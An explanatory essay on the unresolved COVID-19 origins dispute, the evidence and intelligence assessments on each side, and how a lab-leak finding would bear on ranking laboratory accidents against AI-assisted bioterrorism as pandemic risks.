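# The COVID-19 origins dispute and the ranking of lab accidents against AI misuse as pandemic risks

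## What people believe about the origin of COVID-19

The coronavirus SARS-CoV-2 causes the disease COVID-19. The first known patients fell ill in Wuhan, in central China, in December 2019. By May 2023, countries had reported more than 7 million deaths to the World Health Organization (WHO). *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), a report by WHO's scientific advisers, puts the true toll at 20 million or more. Nobody has established how the first person caught the virus. Most of the argument is over whether it came from an infected animal or whether someone caught it during coronavirus research in Wuhan.

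People use their answer to the origin question to argue about future risks. If research started the pandemic, an accident has already killed millions, and it seems natural to rank laboratories as the top pandemic risk, above newer worries such as terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon. Whether that inference holds depends partly on how well founded the belief in a lab origin is, and partly on what people mean by "it came from a lab", which can mean several different things.

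### The possible origins, and some terms

There are five possibilities to keep apart:

- Natural zoonosis: a person catches the virus from a naturally infected animal, outside any research work. A market trader or a farmer would be the obvious candidate.
- Infection during fieldwork: a researcher who is collecting samples from wild bats catches a natural virus and carries it back to the city.
- A lab leak of an unmodified virus: someone in a laboratory catches a natural virus that scientists had collected and stored.
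- A lab leak of a modified virus: the same, except that scientists had altered the virus beforehand.
- Deliberate release: someone spreads the virus on purpose.

Infection during fieldwork and both kinds of lab leak are research-related accidents, because someone is infected unintentionally during research. Only deliberate release is misuse. Official bodies group these possibilities slightly differently. WHO's advisers put fieldwork infections and laboratory breaches under one heading and treated a manipulated virus separately. In 2021 the one US agency that favoured a "laboratory-associated incident" thought it could have involved experiments, animal handling or sampling. So an official who favours a "lab" origin is not necessarily claiming that the virus was engineered.

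Biosafety means measures against accidental infection or release, such as protective clothing and filtered air. Biosecurity means measures against theft, misuse and deliberate release, such as locks and staff vetting. Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new or stronger properties, but the phrase is ambiguous. Neergaard and Swenson (2026) explain in *RFK says he found Fauci's diary in government archives* that it covers both general research and the especially risky experiments that make potential pandemic viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. The dispute is about these risky experiments. On 20 July 2026 the White House approved rules that bar federal money for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (ASPR, 2026), a notice from the US health department's preparedness office.

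AI bio-misuse is the deliberate use of AI systems to help make or release a harmful biological agent. The US government treats it as a current concern alongside laboratory accidents. Under the same July policy, a group from several agencies will monitor developments involving both AI and biology, according to Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026).

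### The evidence for each origin

The case for natural zoonosis starts with the Huanan seafood market in Wuhan, where traders also sold wild animals. In two papers in *Science* in 2022, researchers mapped the earliest known cases and found them centred on the market. A stall-by-stall analysis published in *Cell* in 2024 placed the virus and susceptible wildlife in the same part of the building. According to Michigan Public's *Animal spillover?* (2026), Michael Worobey, an evolutionary biologist who worked on these papers, put at 1 in 10,000 the chance that the virus came from a lab and the first cluster formed at the market by coincidence. Precedent also supports a natural origin, since the SARS virus of 2003 reached people through civets and MERS came through camels. But nobody has found an infected animal from the market, and WHO's advisers could not tell whether the virus first jumped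 to people there or whether an infected person or animal brought it in.

People who suspect a research-related accident point to the Wuhan Institute of Virology (WIV), which had collected and studied bat coronaviruses for years. In 2018 its American partner, the nonprofit EcoHealth Alliance, asked a US defence research agency to fund a project called DEFUSE, which included plans to modify bat coronaviruses. Critics think such work could have produced a feature of SARS-CoV-2 that its closest known relatives lack. The agency rejected the proposal, and nobody has shown that the modifications went ahead. WHO's advisers add that comparable features arise in coronaviruses in nature. The advisers asked China for staff health records, laboratory audits and biosafety documents, received none of them, and concluded that they could neither confirm nor rule out an accident.

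China's withholding of data does not point specifically to a lab leak. It has withheld laboratory records, but also 508 virus sequences from early patients and details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, which supporters of a natural origin would most like to see. US intelligence officials suggested in 2021 that the Chinese government was itself unsure where an investigation would lead. In an April 2025 white paper, Beijing said the virus arrived on frozen goods from abroad, a theory for which WHO's advisers found no new evidence.

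Apart from the secrecy, the two sides rely on different kinds of evidence. Supporters of natural zoonosis have physical traces from a particular place, but not the animal that carried the virus. The case for an accident rests on a laboratory that had the opportunity to cause one, although no trace of the virus has been found there from before the outbreak. Angela Rasmussen, a virologist who worked on the market research, thinks the question is nearly settled. In *Five Reasons Why It Still Wasn't a Lab Leak*, she calls the evidence "incompatible with all lab leak hypotheses proposed", a stronger conclusion than WHO's advisers were willing to draw.

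The best-known book arguing for an accident is *Viral* (2021), by Alina Chan, a molecular biologist at the Broad Institute in Massachusetts, and Matt Ridley, a British science writer. It begins in 2012, when men clearing bat droppings from a mine in south-west China fell ill with a pneumonia that killed three of them. Over the following years, WIV researchers sampled the mine's bats and brought back a virus later named RaTG13, which was the closest known relative of SARS-CoV-2 when the pandemic began. Chan and Ridley stress how slowly this history came out. They also point to a WIV virus database that went offline in September 2019, and to signs that SARS-CoV-2 was well suited to humans from the start. They also set out the argument for natural zoonosis, and do not claim to have proof. Chan argued for a lab leak again in a 2024 *New York Times* essay, which prompted the summary of both sides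 in Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID origin mystery persists* (2024).

WHO's advisers confirm that WIV had held the sample containing the virus RaTG13 since 2012 or 2013, published part of the sequence in 2016, had nearly all of it by 2018, and released it under that new name only in January 2020. But RaTG13's genome is only 96.1% identical to that of SARS-CoV-2. Researchers have since found a closer match, at 96.8%, in bats in Laos, though that virus is also too distant to be the direct source. US intelligence analysts expected a true precursor to be more than 99% similar. So the argument in *Viral* now relies on viruses that the institute may have held but never published, which only its records could confirm or rule out.

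### The intelligence assessments

Intelligence agencies have investigated the virus's origin since 2020. By 2023, every US agency that took part agreed that nobody had developed the virus as a weapon, and almost all agreed that nobody had genetically engineered it. They disagreed about whether the first infection came from an animal or from research.

| Agency | Date | Which origin it thinks more likely | Confidence level |
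|---|---|---|---|
| Four US agencies and the National Intelligence Council | October 2021; same view in June 2023 | Natural zoonosis | Low (2021) |
| FBI | 2021; restated in 2023 | Research-related accident | Moderate |
| US Energy Department | February 2023 | Research-related accident | Low |
| CIA | Undecided in June 2023; took a side in January 2025 | Research-related accident | Low |
| BND (Germany's foreign intelligence service) | 2020; press reports in March 2025 | Research-related accident | None published; a probability of 80–95% |

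A confidence level describes the quality of the evidence behind a judgement, not the probability that the judgement is true. In Michigan Public's *Anthony Fauci invokes Fifth Amendment in Rand Paul Senate hearing* (2026), NPR reporters quote the US government's definition of "low confidence", which is that the information is "scant, questionable, fragmented", or that analysts cannot draw solid conclusions from it. An agency that finds an accident "more likely" with low confidence is putting the probability above 50%, but warning that its estimate could change considerably. The CIA's assessment did change, and officials said in January 2025 that the new view came from re-examining existing material, not from new intelligence.

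A low-confidence judgement does not provide the probability needed to estimate how often laboratories start pandemics. Counting agencies doesn't help much either, since most on both sides reported low confidence, and the FBI and the Energy Department reached the same conclusion for different reasons. When the Energy Department's view became public, Rasmussen objected to news coverage that presented it as proof. She told NPR, as quoted by Michigan Public (2023), that it did not "negate the affirmative evidence" for an animal origin. The BND did give a probability, according to the German newspapers *Die Zeit* and *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, but outsiders have not been able to examine the evidence behind it. WHO asked the German government for information, and the government replied that a report was still in preparation.

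### WHO's 2025 report

WHO's advisers, a group of 27 independent scientists from around the world, published their assessment on 27 June 2025 after more than three years of work. They judged that natural zoonosis had the best scientific support but called the origin as a whole "inconclusive". They had no raw data from any government, including American agencies, and relied mainly on peer-reviewed papers. This somewhat favours zoonosis, because scientists could publish on the market samples but nobody outside WIV could publish on its records. Three members, from China, Russia and Cambodia, asked WHO to leave their names off the assessment, a fourth resigned in June, and one of the remaining members objected to any evaluation of a laboratory incident.

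WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, stressed the gap in the evidence more than the group's leaning towards an animal origin, saying in the news release from WHO (2025) that "all hypotheses must remain on the table". In a *Nature* article of February 2026, whose opening appears in University of Nebraska Medical Center's *COVID's origins*, 23 of the group's original members repeated that most of the peer-reviewed evidence favours an animal origin, but that it is not certain when, where or how the pandemic began. Virologists who study pandemic origins are much less divided than the intelligence agencies. Experts surveyed in 2024 and a panel of practised forecasters both considered natural zoonosis more likely overall.

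### The disclosures of 2026

By then, the US government had publicly endorsed the lab leak theory. Axios' *White House pushes COVID lab leak theory with new website* (2025) reported that on 18 April 2025 the Trump administration turned the White House's COVID information site into a page declaring a lab leak the true origin. The 2026 disclosures were aimed at Anthony Fauci, who directed the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID) from 1984 to 2022 and whose agency had helped to fund EcoHealth Alliance.

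On 13 May 2026 James Erdman, a career CIA officer, told a Senate committee that Fauci had helped steer the intelligence agencies towards a natural origin, according to the Washington Examiner's *CIA whistleblower accuses Fauci of misleading intelligence community on COVID-19 origins* (2026). On 18 June Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, released 67 items that she presented as proof. Her office's announcement, in ODNI's *Press Releases 2026* (2026), described NIAID-funded work at WIV as "now widely viewed as the source of the unintentional lab leak".

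DiResta (2026) went through the documents claim by claim in *Tulsi Gabbard's Fauci Files Don't Prove What She Says They Prove*. She is a researcher at Georgetown University and a sharp critic of Gabbard, but readers can check her points. The files contain no assessment that NIAID-funded research caused the pandemic, and they identify no funded virus that became SARS-CoV-2. They show that Fauci recommended scientists for the agencies to consult in June 2021. They also show that one official questioned whether to accept such advice from a policymaker, and that others rejected Fauci as an outside reviewer because of the apparent conflict of interest.

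In one of the June documents, an official who had briefed Congress mentions an older allegation that the CIA paid its own analysts to back away from a lab-leak judgement. House Republicans made that allegation public in September 2023, and the CIA replied that it does not pay analysts to reach particular conclusions. The document also offers a more ordinary explanation, that new information arrived the day before publication and held up the assessment. This is evidence of a late delay, but not of a bribe.

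The most substantial item may be a May 2020 assessment by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory in California. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab's conditions were ripe* reports that Livermore's analysts judged conditions at WIV ripe for a possible release. This finding helps explain why some officials took the possibility of an accident seriously so early. However, it concerns what could have happened at the institute and is weaker than evidence that a release occurred.

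In late July Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee, published more than 1,000 pages of Fauci's private diary. In *Opening Statement of Chairman Rand Paul* (Paul, 2026), he accused Fauci of promoting a natural origin in public while knowing of "a mountain of evidence" for a laboratory origin. The diary is more mixed. Fauci noted on 1 February 2020 that scientists on a call did not all agree, and later wrote that he was "almost certain" of a natural jump between species while keeping an open mind about a lab leak.

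At the hearing on 29 July, Fauci invoked his constitutional right against self-incrimination more than 100 times and accused Paul of an obsession with prosecuting him. His lawyer called the accusations "false and disgraceful". Fauci has long denied lying to Congress about gain-of-function research and says he was using the narrow definition, which covers only the riskiest experiments. More than 150 scientists signed a letter in his defence. The White House renewed its lab-leak claims that week, according to the headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Fauci Refuses to Testify as White House Renews Lab Leak Claims* (2026). Neergaard and Swenson, who reported on the hearing for the Associated Press, found no new scientific evidence for a leak.

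On 23 November, Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired CIA officer disputes the intelligence director's claim that the office cannot release more records about COVID-19's origins. The officer says the origins reports remained readable after redaction.

### What the American public believes

Since early in the pandemic, most Americans have thought that the virus probably came from a laboratory. In a poll of 4–7 March 2023 for *The Economist*, YouGov (2023) found that 66% thought it "definitely or probably true" that the virus had come from a Chinese laboratory, up from 54% in May 2020 and 59% in mid-2021. The 2023 figure was 85% among Republicans and 53% among Democrats. Estimates vary with the pollster and the method, and TIPP put belief in a lab origin at 52% in March 2023.

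Mahoning Matters' *Do you trust what government says on COVID origins?* reported that in the *Economist*/YouGov poll of 23–26 May 2025, the share of Americans calling the claim true had dropped to 57%, with 17% calling it false and 25% unsure. The share had barely changed among Republicans, at 81%, but had fallen to 40% among Democrats. The poll, taken a month after the White House put up its lab-leak page, also found that 60% of Americans had little or no trust in what the government said about the virus's origin.

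Far fewer people clearly believed in a laboratory accident than these majorities suggest. In the March 2023 poll, in which two-thirds of Americans blamed a Chinese lab, YouGov also asked whether someone had released the virus on purpose. Overall, 46% thought so and 34% rejected the idea, while among Republicans two-thirds thought so. Anyone who believed in an accident should have been among the 34%, so at most about a third of Americans clearly held that view.

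## How much the origin should change estimates of future lab accidents

The argument that runs from COVID-19 to laboratories as the top pandemic risk has three steps:

1. COVID-19 came from a lab.
2. So lab-caused pandemics are more frequent than people thought.
3. So they outrank other sources of pandemics, including AI bio-misuse.

"Lab" here usually covers any research-related accident. Someone can accept one step in the argument and reject the next. They can also think laboratories are very dangerous while believing that COVID-19 came from an animal.

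### How probable an accident is

The argument has to start from a probability that COVID-19 came from a lab. Most intelligence agencies have not given one, but two groups did in early 2024.

Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues (2024), in *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic*, surveyed virologists, epidemiologists and a few other specialists for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank. They invited 1,138 experts and received usable answers from 168, in 47 countries. The answers were anonymous, and the team left out countries that Freedom House rates "not free", including China and Russia. On average, the experts put the probability of natural zoonosis at 77% and of a research-related accident at 21%. The median for a natural origin was 90%, but one expert in five gave other origins at least a 50% chance.

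Only 15% of the experts invited took part in the survey, and some joined on the recommendation of others, who may have suggested like-minded colleagues. Critics doubted that the participants knew the case well. According to Medical Brief, just 22% said they were familiar with DEFUSE, the rejected 2018 proposal that is central to the argument for a lab leak. A third said they knew a paper that the survey team had invented to check honesty and attention. Gilles Demaneuf, a data scientist who argues for a lab origin, called at least 78% of the respondents "very badly informed". Seth Baum, a co-author of the survey, replied that people who knew more of the documents did not hold significantly different views on the origin. His reply is less convincing because it relies on the same self-reported familiarity that the invented paper called into question.

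About half the respondents said that major gaps remain in what is known about the origin. In *Specialist Opinion*, Simon Wain-Hobson, a virologist and critic of gain-of-function research, asked how a scientist who thinks so can hold a strong opinion about the answer. The 77% is probably a fair picture of what people in these fields tend to believe, but not all 168 respondents had studied the evidence.

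Good Judgment's *Superforecasting the Origins of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2024) reports the views of 54 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. They debated the question online from December 2023 to February 2024, with readings from both sides. As a group, they put the probability at 74% for natural zoonosis, 25% for a research-related accident and 1% for anything else. They did not reach a consensus, and ten of the 54 thought an accident the most likely cause. They disagreed most about whether Chinese officials' behaviour indicated a cover-up or was how an authoritarian government reacts to any crisis it can't control. The forecasters' and experts' results are not fully independent, because John Halstead, a political philosopher making a documentary about the origin, initiated both projects, and the forecasters drew on the experts' published work. But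 the forecasters had studied the case for a leak, so their figure is harder to dismiss as ignorance of it.

Some people have tried to calculate the probability of a lab leak more formally, using Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a belief given new evidence. But the result depends on the inputs they choose. *What do I think of this Bayesian analysis* (2025), on a Columbia University statistics blog, includes the advice not to use "numbers that you pulled out of a hat". The calculations below use 25% for someone who agrees with the superforecasters and 66% for someone who thinks a leak is about twice as likely as the alternative.

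### Alexander's calculation

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in January 2024 that even proof of a lab leak should not change anyone's estimate of future risk very much. His Astral Codex Ten essay, *Against Learning From Dramatic Events*, includes a worked example that he calls "fake Bayesian math" because he made up the inputs.

Before COVID-19, his imaginary reasoner has two theories. On one, lab leaks are common, and there is a 33% chance per decade that one causes a pandemic. On the other they are rare, and the chance is 10%. The reasoner thinks the theories equally likely, so the overall estimate is the average:

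0.5 × 33% + 0.5 × 10% = 21.5% per decade

Now a lab-caused pandemic happens. Each theory gains or loses credibility according to how strongly it predicted the event. The probability that leaks are common becomes:

(0.5 × 0.33) ÷ (0.5 × 0.33 + 0.5 × 0.10) = 0.165 ÷ 0.215 ≈ 77%

The "rare" theory has the remaining 23% probability. The estimate for the next decade is then 0.77 × 33% + 0.23 × 10%, or about 27.7%. Alexander rounds a little differently and gets 27.5%.

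If COVID-19 was natural, the decade passed without a lab-caused pandemic. The "common" theory gave that outcome a 67% chance and the "rare" theory 90%, so the probability that leaks are common falls to:

(0.5 × 0.67) ÷ (0.5 × 0.67 + 0.5 × 0.90) = 0.335 ÷ 0.785 ≈ 43%

The new estimate is 19.8%, so the answer to the Wuhan dispute changes this reasoner's estimate by about eight percentage points. Alexander argues that anyone who would ban dangerous virology at 27.5% per decade should probably also ban it at 20%.

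### Other starting points

Alexander's result depends heavily on the numbers he chose. If the chance of a leak is instead 20% under one theory and 1% under the other, and the theories are again equally likely, the starting estimate is 10.5%. A leak is twenty times more probable under the first theory, so proof of a leak almost rules out the second. The estimate then rises to 19.1%, nearly double, whereas Alexander's rose by less than a third.

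If two theories are equally likely, a proven leak raises the estimated risk by the square of half the gap between their estimates, divided by the starting average. The estimates from Alexander's two theories are fairly close relative to their average, and leaks are already a serious risk under both, so one leak is only weak evidence for one theory over the other.

If the two theories start out equally likely, a proven leak can at most double the estimate. The estimate can rise more for someone who had largely dismissed the danger. Someone who gave the 20% theory a 5% chance of being right and the 1% theory 95% would start at about 2% per decade, and a proven leak would raise their estimate more than fivefold, to 10.7%.

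When the origin is uncertain, the estimate is the average of the results for a proven leak and a proven natural origin, weighted by the probability of each. The table gives the chance of a lab-caused pandemic per decade for all three people.

| Theories held before COVID-19 | Starting estimate | Natural origin proven | 25% belief in a leak | 66% belief in a leak | Leak proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
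| 33% or 10%, equally likely | 21.5% | 19.8% | 21.8% | 25.0% | 27.7% |
| 20% or 1%, equally likely | 10.5% | 9.5% | 11.9% | 15.8% | 19.1% |
| 20% or 1%, with only a 5% chance that 20% is right | 2.0% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 7.7% | 10.7% |

The superforecasters give a 25% chance that COVID-19 came from a lab leak. If Alexander's reasoner accepts that figure, their estimate of future risk hardly changes, because they already gave a lab-caused pandemic a probability of about 21%. The sceptic's estimate doubles, even though no one has proved there was a leak.

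Alexander cautions that people who think an event very unlikely should want strong evidence before believing it has happened, which is why most of us discount eyewitness reports of UFOs. This applies mostly to the sceptic, whose low starting estimate makes proof of a leak more informative but also makes a leak harder to believe in on the available evidence. The 25% and 66% in the table must be beliefs that already account for this.

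### What specialists expected

Which row is realistic? Lab accidents were already known to happen. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* (Cohen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) cites more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016. They include a smallpox outbreak linked to a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and three lab-associated outbreaks of the first SARS virus in 2003 and 2004. These outbreaks killed few people. Nobody could tell from this record how likely such an accident was to cause a worldwide outbreak.

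Estimates of the chance that an accident in gain-of-function research would start a pandemic differed widely. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis written before the COVID-19 pandemic, describes the best-known disagreement. Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, two public health researchers, used infection records from high-containment laboratories to estimate a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of a pandemic for each year that a laboratory did such research. Ron Fouchier, a virologist who had done the disputed research on bird flu, used the same data but allowed for his own laboratory's extra precautions, and estimated one pandemic every 33 billion years.

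Estimates for the world as a whole are closer together:

- In 2017 *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* put the chance of a pandemic from research on potential pandemic pathogens at 0.016% to 0.8% a year, or roughly 0.2% to 8% per decade. About half of this was for deliberate misuse of the research.
- Lynn Klotz, whose work Cohen and colleagues cite, estimated a pandemic risk of about 2.5% over five years from 14 laboratories working on modified bird flu. That is about 5% per decade from one kind of research.
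- Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and experts for the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. The median was 0.3%, equivalent to about 3% per decade, and it covers both accidents and deliberate release.

The last figure comes from people who had lived through COVID-19 and had presumably made up their minds about its origin. All three figures are well below Alexander's 21%. If they reflect what specialists think, a proven leak should surprise specialists more than it surprises his reasoner, and the lower rows of the table are the better guide.

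A reader of Astral Codex Ten made the same complaint, asking why the starting figure wasn't "way under 1%". Another pointed out that COVID-19 did not arrive in the first decade on record. If Alexander's reasoner had first lived through four decades with no lab-caused pandemic, the estimate would have fallen from 21.5% to about 15%, and a leak would only have returned it to 21.5%. But the same reader noted that the 1977 flu pandemic may also have come from a laboratory, in which case a COVID-19 leak would be the second lab-caused pandemic.

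### Objections to treating COVID-19 as one data point

William Briggs, a statistician, regards Alexander's calculation as correct but useless. His main objection, in *How Not To Think Like A Bayesian Rationalist*, is that most people had no estimate to update. He thinks most people asked in late 2019 about the chance of a deadly lab leak would have answered "How would I know?", and rightly. Since then the meaning of "lab leak" has changed along with the evidence, so there was never one fixed hypothesis to update. Briggs is right about how people came to their views, but someone forming an estimate for the first time still has to base it on something, and the record of past accidents is a better basis than the one event that made them think about it.

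Alexander accepts that a single event can also expose a flawed model. One of his readers had assumed that any laboratory doing risky work on viruses resembled the maximum-containment one near their home. The reader then learned that scientists in Wuhan had studied animal respiratory viruses under much looser precautions, and raised their estimate of the risk of lab accidents. That seems a sound reason to raise it, but it doesn't depend on where COVID-19 came from, because the precautions were just as loose even if the virus came from a market.

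The kind of accident also matters. Another reader observed that a ban on gain-of-function research would not have stopped a natural virus from escaping after researchers brought it back from a cave. A proven leak of an unmodified virus would be strong evidence about the risks of collecting and storing samples, but only weak evidence about the risks of experiments that alter viruses. An infection during fieldwork would be even weaker evidence about conditions inside laboratories.

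In Marginal Revolution's *What Follows from Lab Leak?* (2025), the economist Alex Tabarrok argues, contrary to Alexander, that a lab origin would raise the total risk of pandemics. He reasons that taking COVID-19 off the list of natural pandemics hardly lowers the estimate for those, because they have a long history, while adding it to the laboratory side raises that estimate a lot, because the source is new. He also thinks the risk is growing, since the research in Wuhan was not unusual and is becoming cheaper and easier to do. Much of the disagreement arises because Tabarrok treats lab-caused pandemics as a recent discovery, as the sceptic in the table does, while Alexander thinks sensible people had allowed for them all along.

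They disagree less about what to do. Tabarrok wants international inspections and stricter containment for high-risk work, and argues that these would cost very little compared with the tens of trillions of dollars lost to COVID-19. That reasoning holds even at the sceptic's starting estimate. A 2% chance per decade of a pandemic that kills 20 million people amounts to 400,000 expected deaths, which would justify substantial spending on laboratory safety whether or not COVID-19 came from a laboratory.

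### Why proof would still matter politically

Alexander concedes that dramatic events may teach a well-informed person little but are still "very important from a coordination point of view". In his example, people in Hollywood already knew that sexual abuse was common there, but few would risk campaigning against it alone. After the allegations against the film producer Harvey Weinstein, everyone who wanted change could see that the others were ready to act too. Proof of a lab leak could similarly help people who already favour tighter control of virology to act together.

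Ackerman and colleagues asked the experts they surveyed to imagine that investigators had established the origin of COVID-19. If it was an accident, 42% said they would raise their estimate of the chance that the next pandemic would also start with one, and 47% said they would not change it. The team did not ask how much they would raise it. An accidental origin would lead 74% to change their views on how to prevent the first human infections, compared with 46% for a natural origin. Proof of an accident would apparently affect these experts' views on prevention more than their forecasts.

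Some of the answers look careless. When asked about the same imagined accident, 22% of respondents said it would make a natural origin for the next pandemic more likely, and only 15% said it would make one less likely.

The survey also gives reason to doubt that laboratories would become the leading risk. Nine in ten experts named natural zoonosis as the most likely source of the next pandemic, and 8% named a research-related accident. These figures are shares of experts, not probabilities. When asked for probabilities, virologists gave a lab accident 8% on average and epidemiologists 21%. Either estimate could rise considerably and natural pandemics would still rank first.

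### From accidents to AI misuse

Ranking accidents above AI bio-misuse also requires an estimate of misuse, which proof of a lab leak would barely change. The number of attacks depends on how many people want to cause a pandemic, whether they have the ability, and whether anyone stops them, rather than on how many people do risky research and how careful they are, which determine the number of accidents.

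Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, estimates the risk from factors of this second kind. He considers only attacks by individuals and very small groups, and concludes that the annual chance of such an attack causing an epidemic might rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI systems gave attackers substantial help and nobody took further precautions. He stresses that the uncertainty is large. In the table above, the annual risk from accidents is 1% to 3% if a leak is proven. The risk from accidents might therefore equal or somewhat exceed the risk from this sort of misuse, but that conclusion compares figures based on invented starting points with a rough estimate for one type of attacker.

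A leak could bear indirectly on misuse, because it would show that a virus from a laboratory can start a pandemic. That matters to anyone judging whether a deliberate release would spread. But even if COVID-19 had a natural origin, it shows almost as clearly how far a new virus can travel. Ridley's argument that the pandemic alerted bad actors to what a virus can do holds for either origin.

Forecasters can revise their estimates of human-caused epidemics for reasons unrelated to Wuhan. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the annual risk at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if an AI system could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The institute then found that an OpenAI model had already done so. In a later survey by Parry and colleagues,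 the median forecast fell from 0.3% to 0.2% after participants learned that AI models from mid-2025 had given novices no significant help with practical laboratory tasks.

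## Who ranks lab accidents above AI misuse, and who does not

A person's view of where COVID-19 came from does not determine which future risk they think is larger. Someone who thinks the virus came from a laboratory, for example, can still worry more about terrorists using AI than about lab accidents. Few people have published a comparison of lab accidents and AI misuse. Matt Ridley, Chan's co-author on *Viral*, comes closest, but he mostly compares virus research with a different AI risk.

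### Ridley and Chan

Ridley's *Virology poses a far greater threat to the world than AI* appeared in The Spectator Australia in 2023, soon after governments met at Bletchley Park in England to discuss AI safety. He says that COVID-19 probably came from a Wuhan laboratory, yet hardly anyone is trying to regulate risky virology because scientists resist it, while the world is in a "moral panic" about AI. He argues that the danger has grown even if the virus did not come from the laboratory, because the fact that it could have showed hostile states and criminals how easily a virus could wreck the world economy. As an example of such criminals, he cites a secret, chaotic laboratory that a council officer found by chance in Reedley, California. It held samples of several dangerous viruses, and a congressional committee concluded that nobody knows how many similar laboratories exist.

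Ridley discusses the danger of AI going rogue, which he calls a "still fairly remote risk", but not the danger of people using AI to make a pathogen. His worry about misuse by hostile states and criminals is also a reason to fear AI bio-misuse, since tools that make virology easier could help the same people. He therefore makes a case for ranking virology as a whole above rogue AI, but his article does not show that lab accidents are a greater risk than AI bio-misuse.

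In *Is another pandemic really inevitable?*, Ridley ranks lab accidents more directly against natural outbreaks. He argues that an animal virus that has just reached humans often kills a large share of the people it infects but spreads poorly, so doctors can usually stop it. A virus that has adapted to human cells in a lab may spread well from the start. He concludes that an outbreak from a lab leak is much more likely to go global than a natural one. But his only example of a lab-adapted virus is the one that causes COVID-19, so his conclusion depends on his view of its origin. He also says that the world went 101 years after 1918 without a severe respiratory pandemic, which overlooks the flu pandemics of 1957 and 1968 that each killed about a million people.

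By March 2026, when he lectured at the US National Institutes of Health, Ridley had come to think the lab-leak theory was "almost certainly" correct, according to the *Transcript of Matt Ridley's lecture at NIH*. He also said more about terrorism, arguing that bioterrorists learn from the failure to find the origin that they could get away with an attack, and that the next pandemic "possibly could be" such an attack. An audience member then asked about the dangers of AI research, mentioning both bioterrorists and a superintelligent system connected to an automated laboratory. Ridley said he was no expert and answered only the part about superintelligence, suggesting that rival AI systems would hold each other back as competing species do. He did not rank AI misuse against lab accidents.

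Chan has focused on who should oversee the research. In a 2025 report by CBS News, she calls for a full investigation of COVID-19's origin and for an independent body to oversee high-risk laboratories, modelled on the agency that investigates American plane crashes. She estimates that dozens or perhaps hundreds of scientists handle pathogens that could cause a pandemic. She says that letting them regulate themselves leaves the world "one scientist's bad day away from a pandemic". She also gave a conference talk titled *The challenges of leaving laboratory outbreaks to scientists* (Chan, 2024). The CBS article does not mention AI, and someone who thought AI bio-misuse was the larger danger could also support her proposal.

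### The Rees–Pinker bet

Some people count accidents and attacks as a single risk. In 2017 Martin Rees, then Britain's Astronomer Royal, bet Steven Pinker, a psychologist at Harvard, $400 for charity that one case of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months. Those six months had to begin by the end of 2020. By "bioerror" Rees meant an accident with the same effect as a terrorist attack.

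Rees expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He doubted that governments could enforce rules on biotechnology worldwide any better than they enforce drug laws. Pinker answered that people take pessimists too seriously, and that any specific kind of extreme event that has never happened is unlikely. He added that few people want senseless destruction, and fewer still have the skill and discipline to engineer a dangerous virus. This last point is a good reason to doubt predictions of terrorism, but it doesn't apply to accidents, which require no malice.

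COVID-19 easily passed a million casualties, but the bet excluded natural pandemics, so the result depended on the virus's origin. Rees and Pinker explain in a joint *New Statesman* article, *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (Rees, 2021), that most experts favoured a natural origin when the bet fell due in January 2021. A natural origin would have made Pinker the winner, but both thought a leak was possible and agreed to wait.

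In 2022 Rees and Pinker set a new deadline, according to Ridley, who is a friend of both. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, two public health agencies from a list of 11 had said that a lab leak was more likely than not. The list included WHO, China's disease control agency and Public Health England, which no longer exists. It included no intelligence agencies, some of which had favoured an accident. Shortly before the deadline Ridley went through the list, found no agency that had taken that position, and predicted that Pinker would win by default.

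A win on those terms would be little evidence of where the virus came from. Pinker told Ridley that he put the probability of a lab leak at 0.6, and Rees thought the odds had "tilted in favour" of one. They have similar views on the origin but disagree about the future. The "real nightmare" in their joint article is a deranged loner with expertise in biotechnology who does not care how many people die. Pinker thinks mishaps, incompetence and surveillance usually defeat such plots, while Rees replies that one success would be too many. Both want independent monitoring of laboratories that study lethal pathogens.

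### Accidents that involve AI or weapons

Ashish Jha, who coordinated the Biden administration's response to COVID-19, told reporters for Axios' *A convergence of biological risks* in August 2026 that he worries most about "an accidental release from a deliberate program", not a state's decision to use a biological weapon. Such a release would be both an accident and a result of misuse. Jha has since founded a company that aims to detect biological threats, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but such a release has happened before. In his 2026 lecture, Ridley cited a 1979 anthrax outbreak in the Soviet Union that came from a weapons laboratory, which the authorities took 12 years to admit. If AI helped a state expand such a programme, it would also increase the risk of accidents.

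AI could also make accidents more likely in ordinary research. A former senior health official from the Trump administration told Axios that more laboratories now do risky work on viruses, and that AI lets people with limited experience attempt experiments with a better chance of success. These people may know less about safety than the specialists who used to do this work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026) describes a June 2025 meeting of experts whose agenda included AI's effects on both accidental releases and bioweapons.

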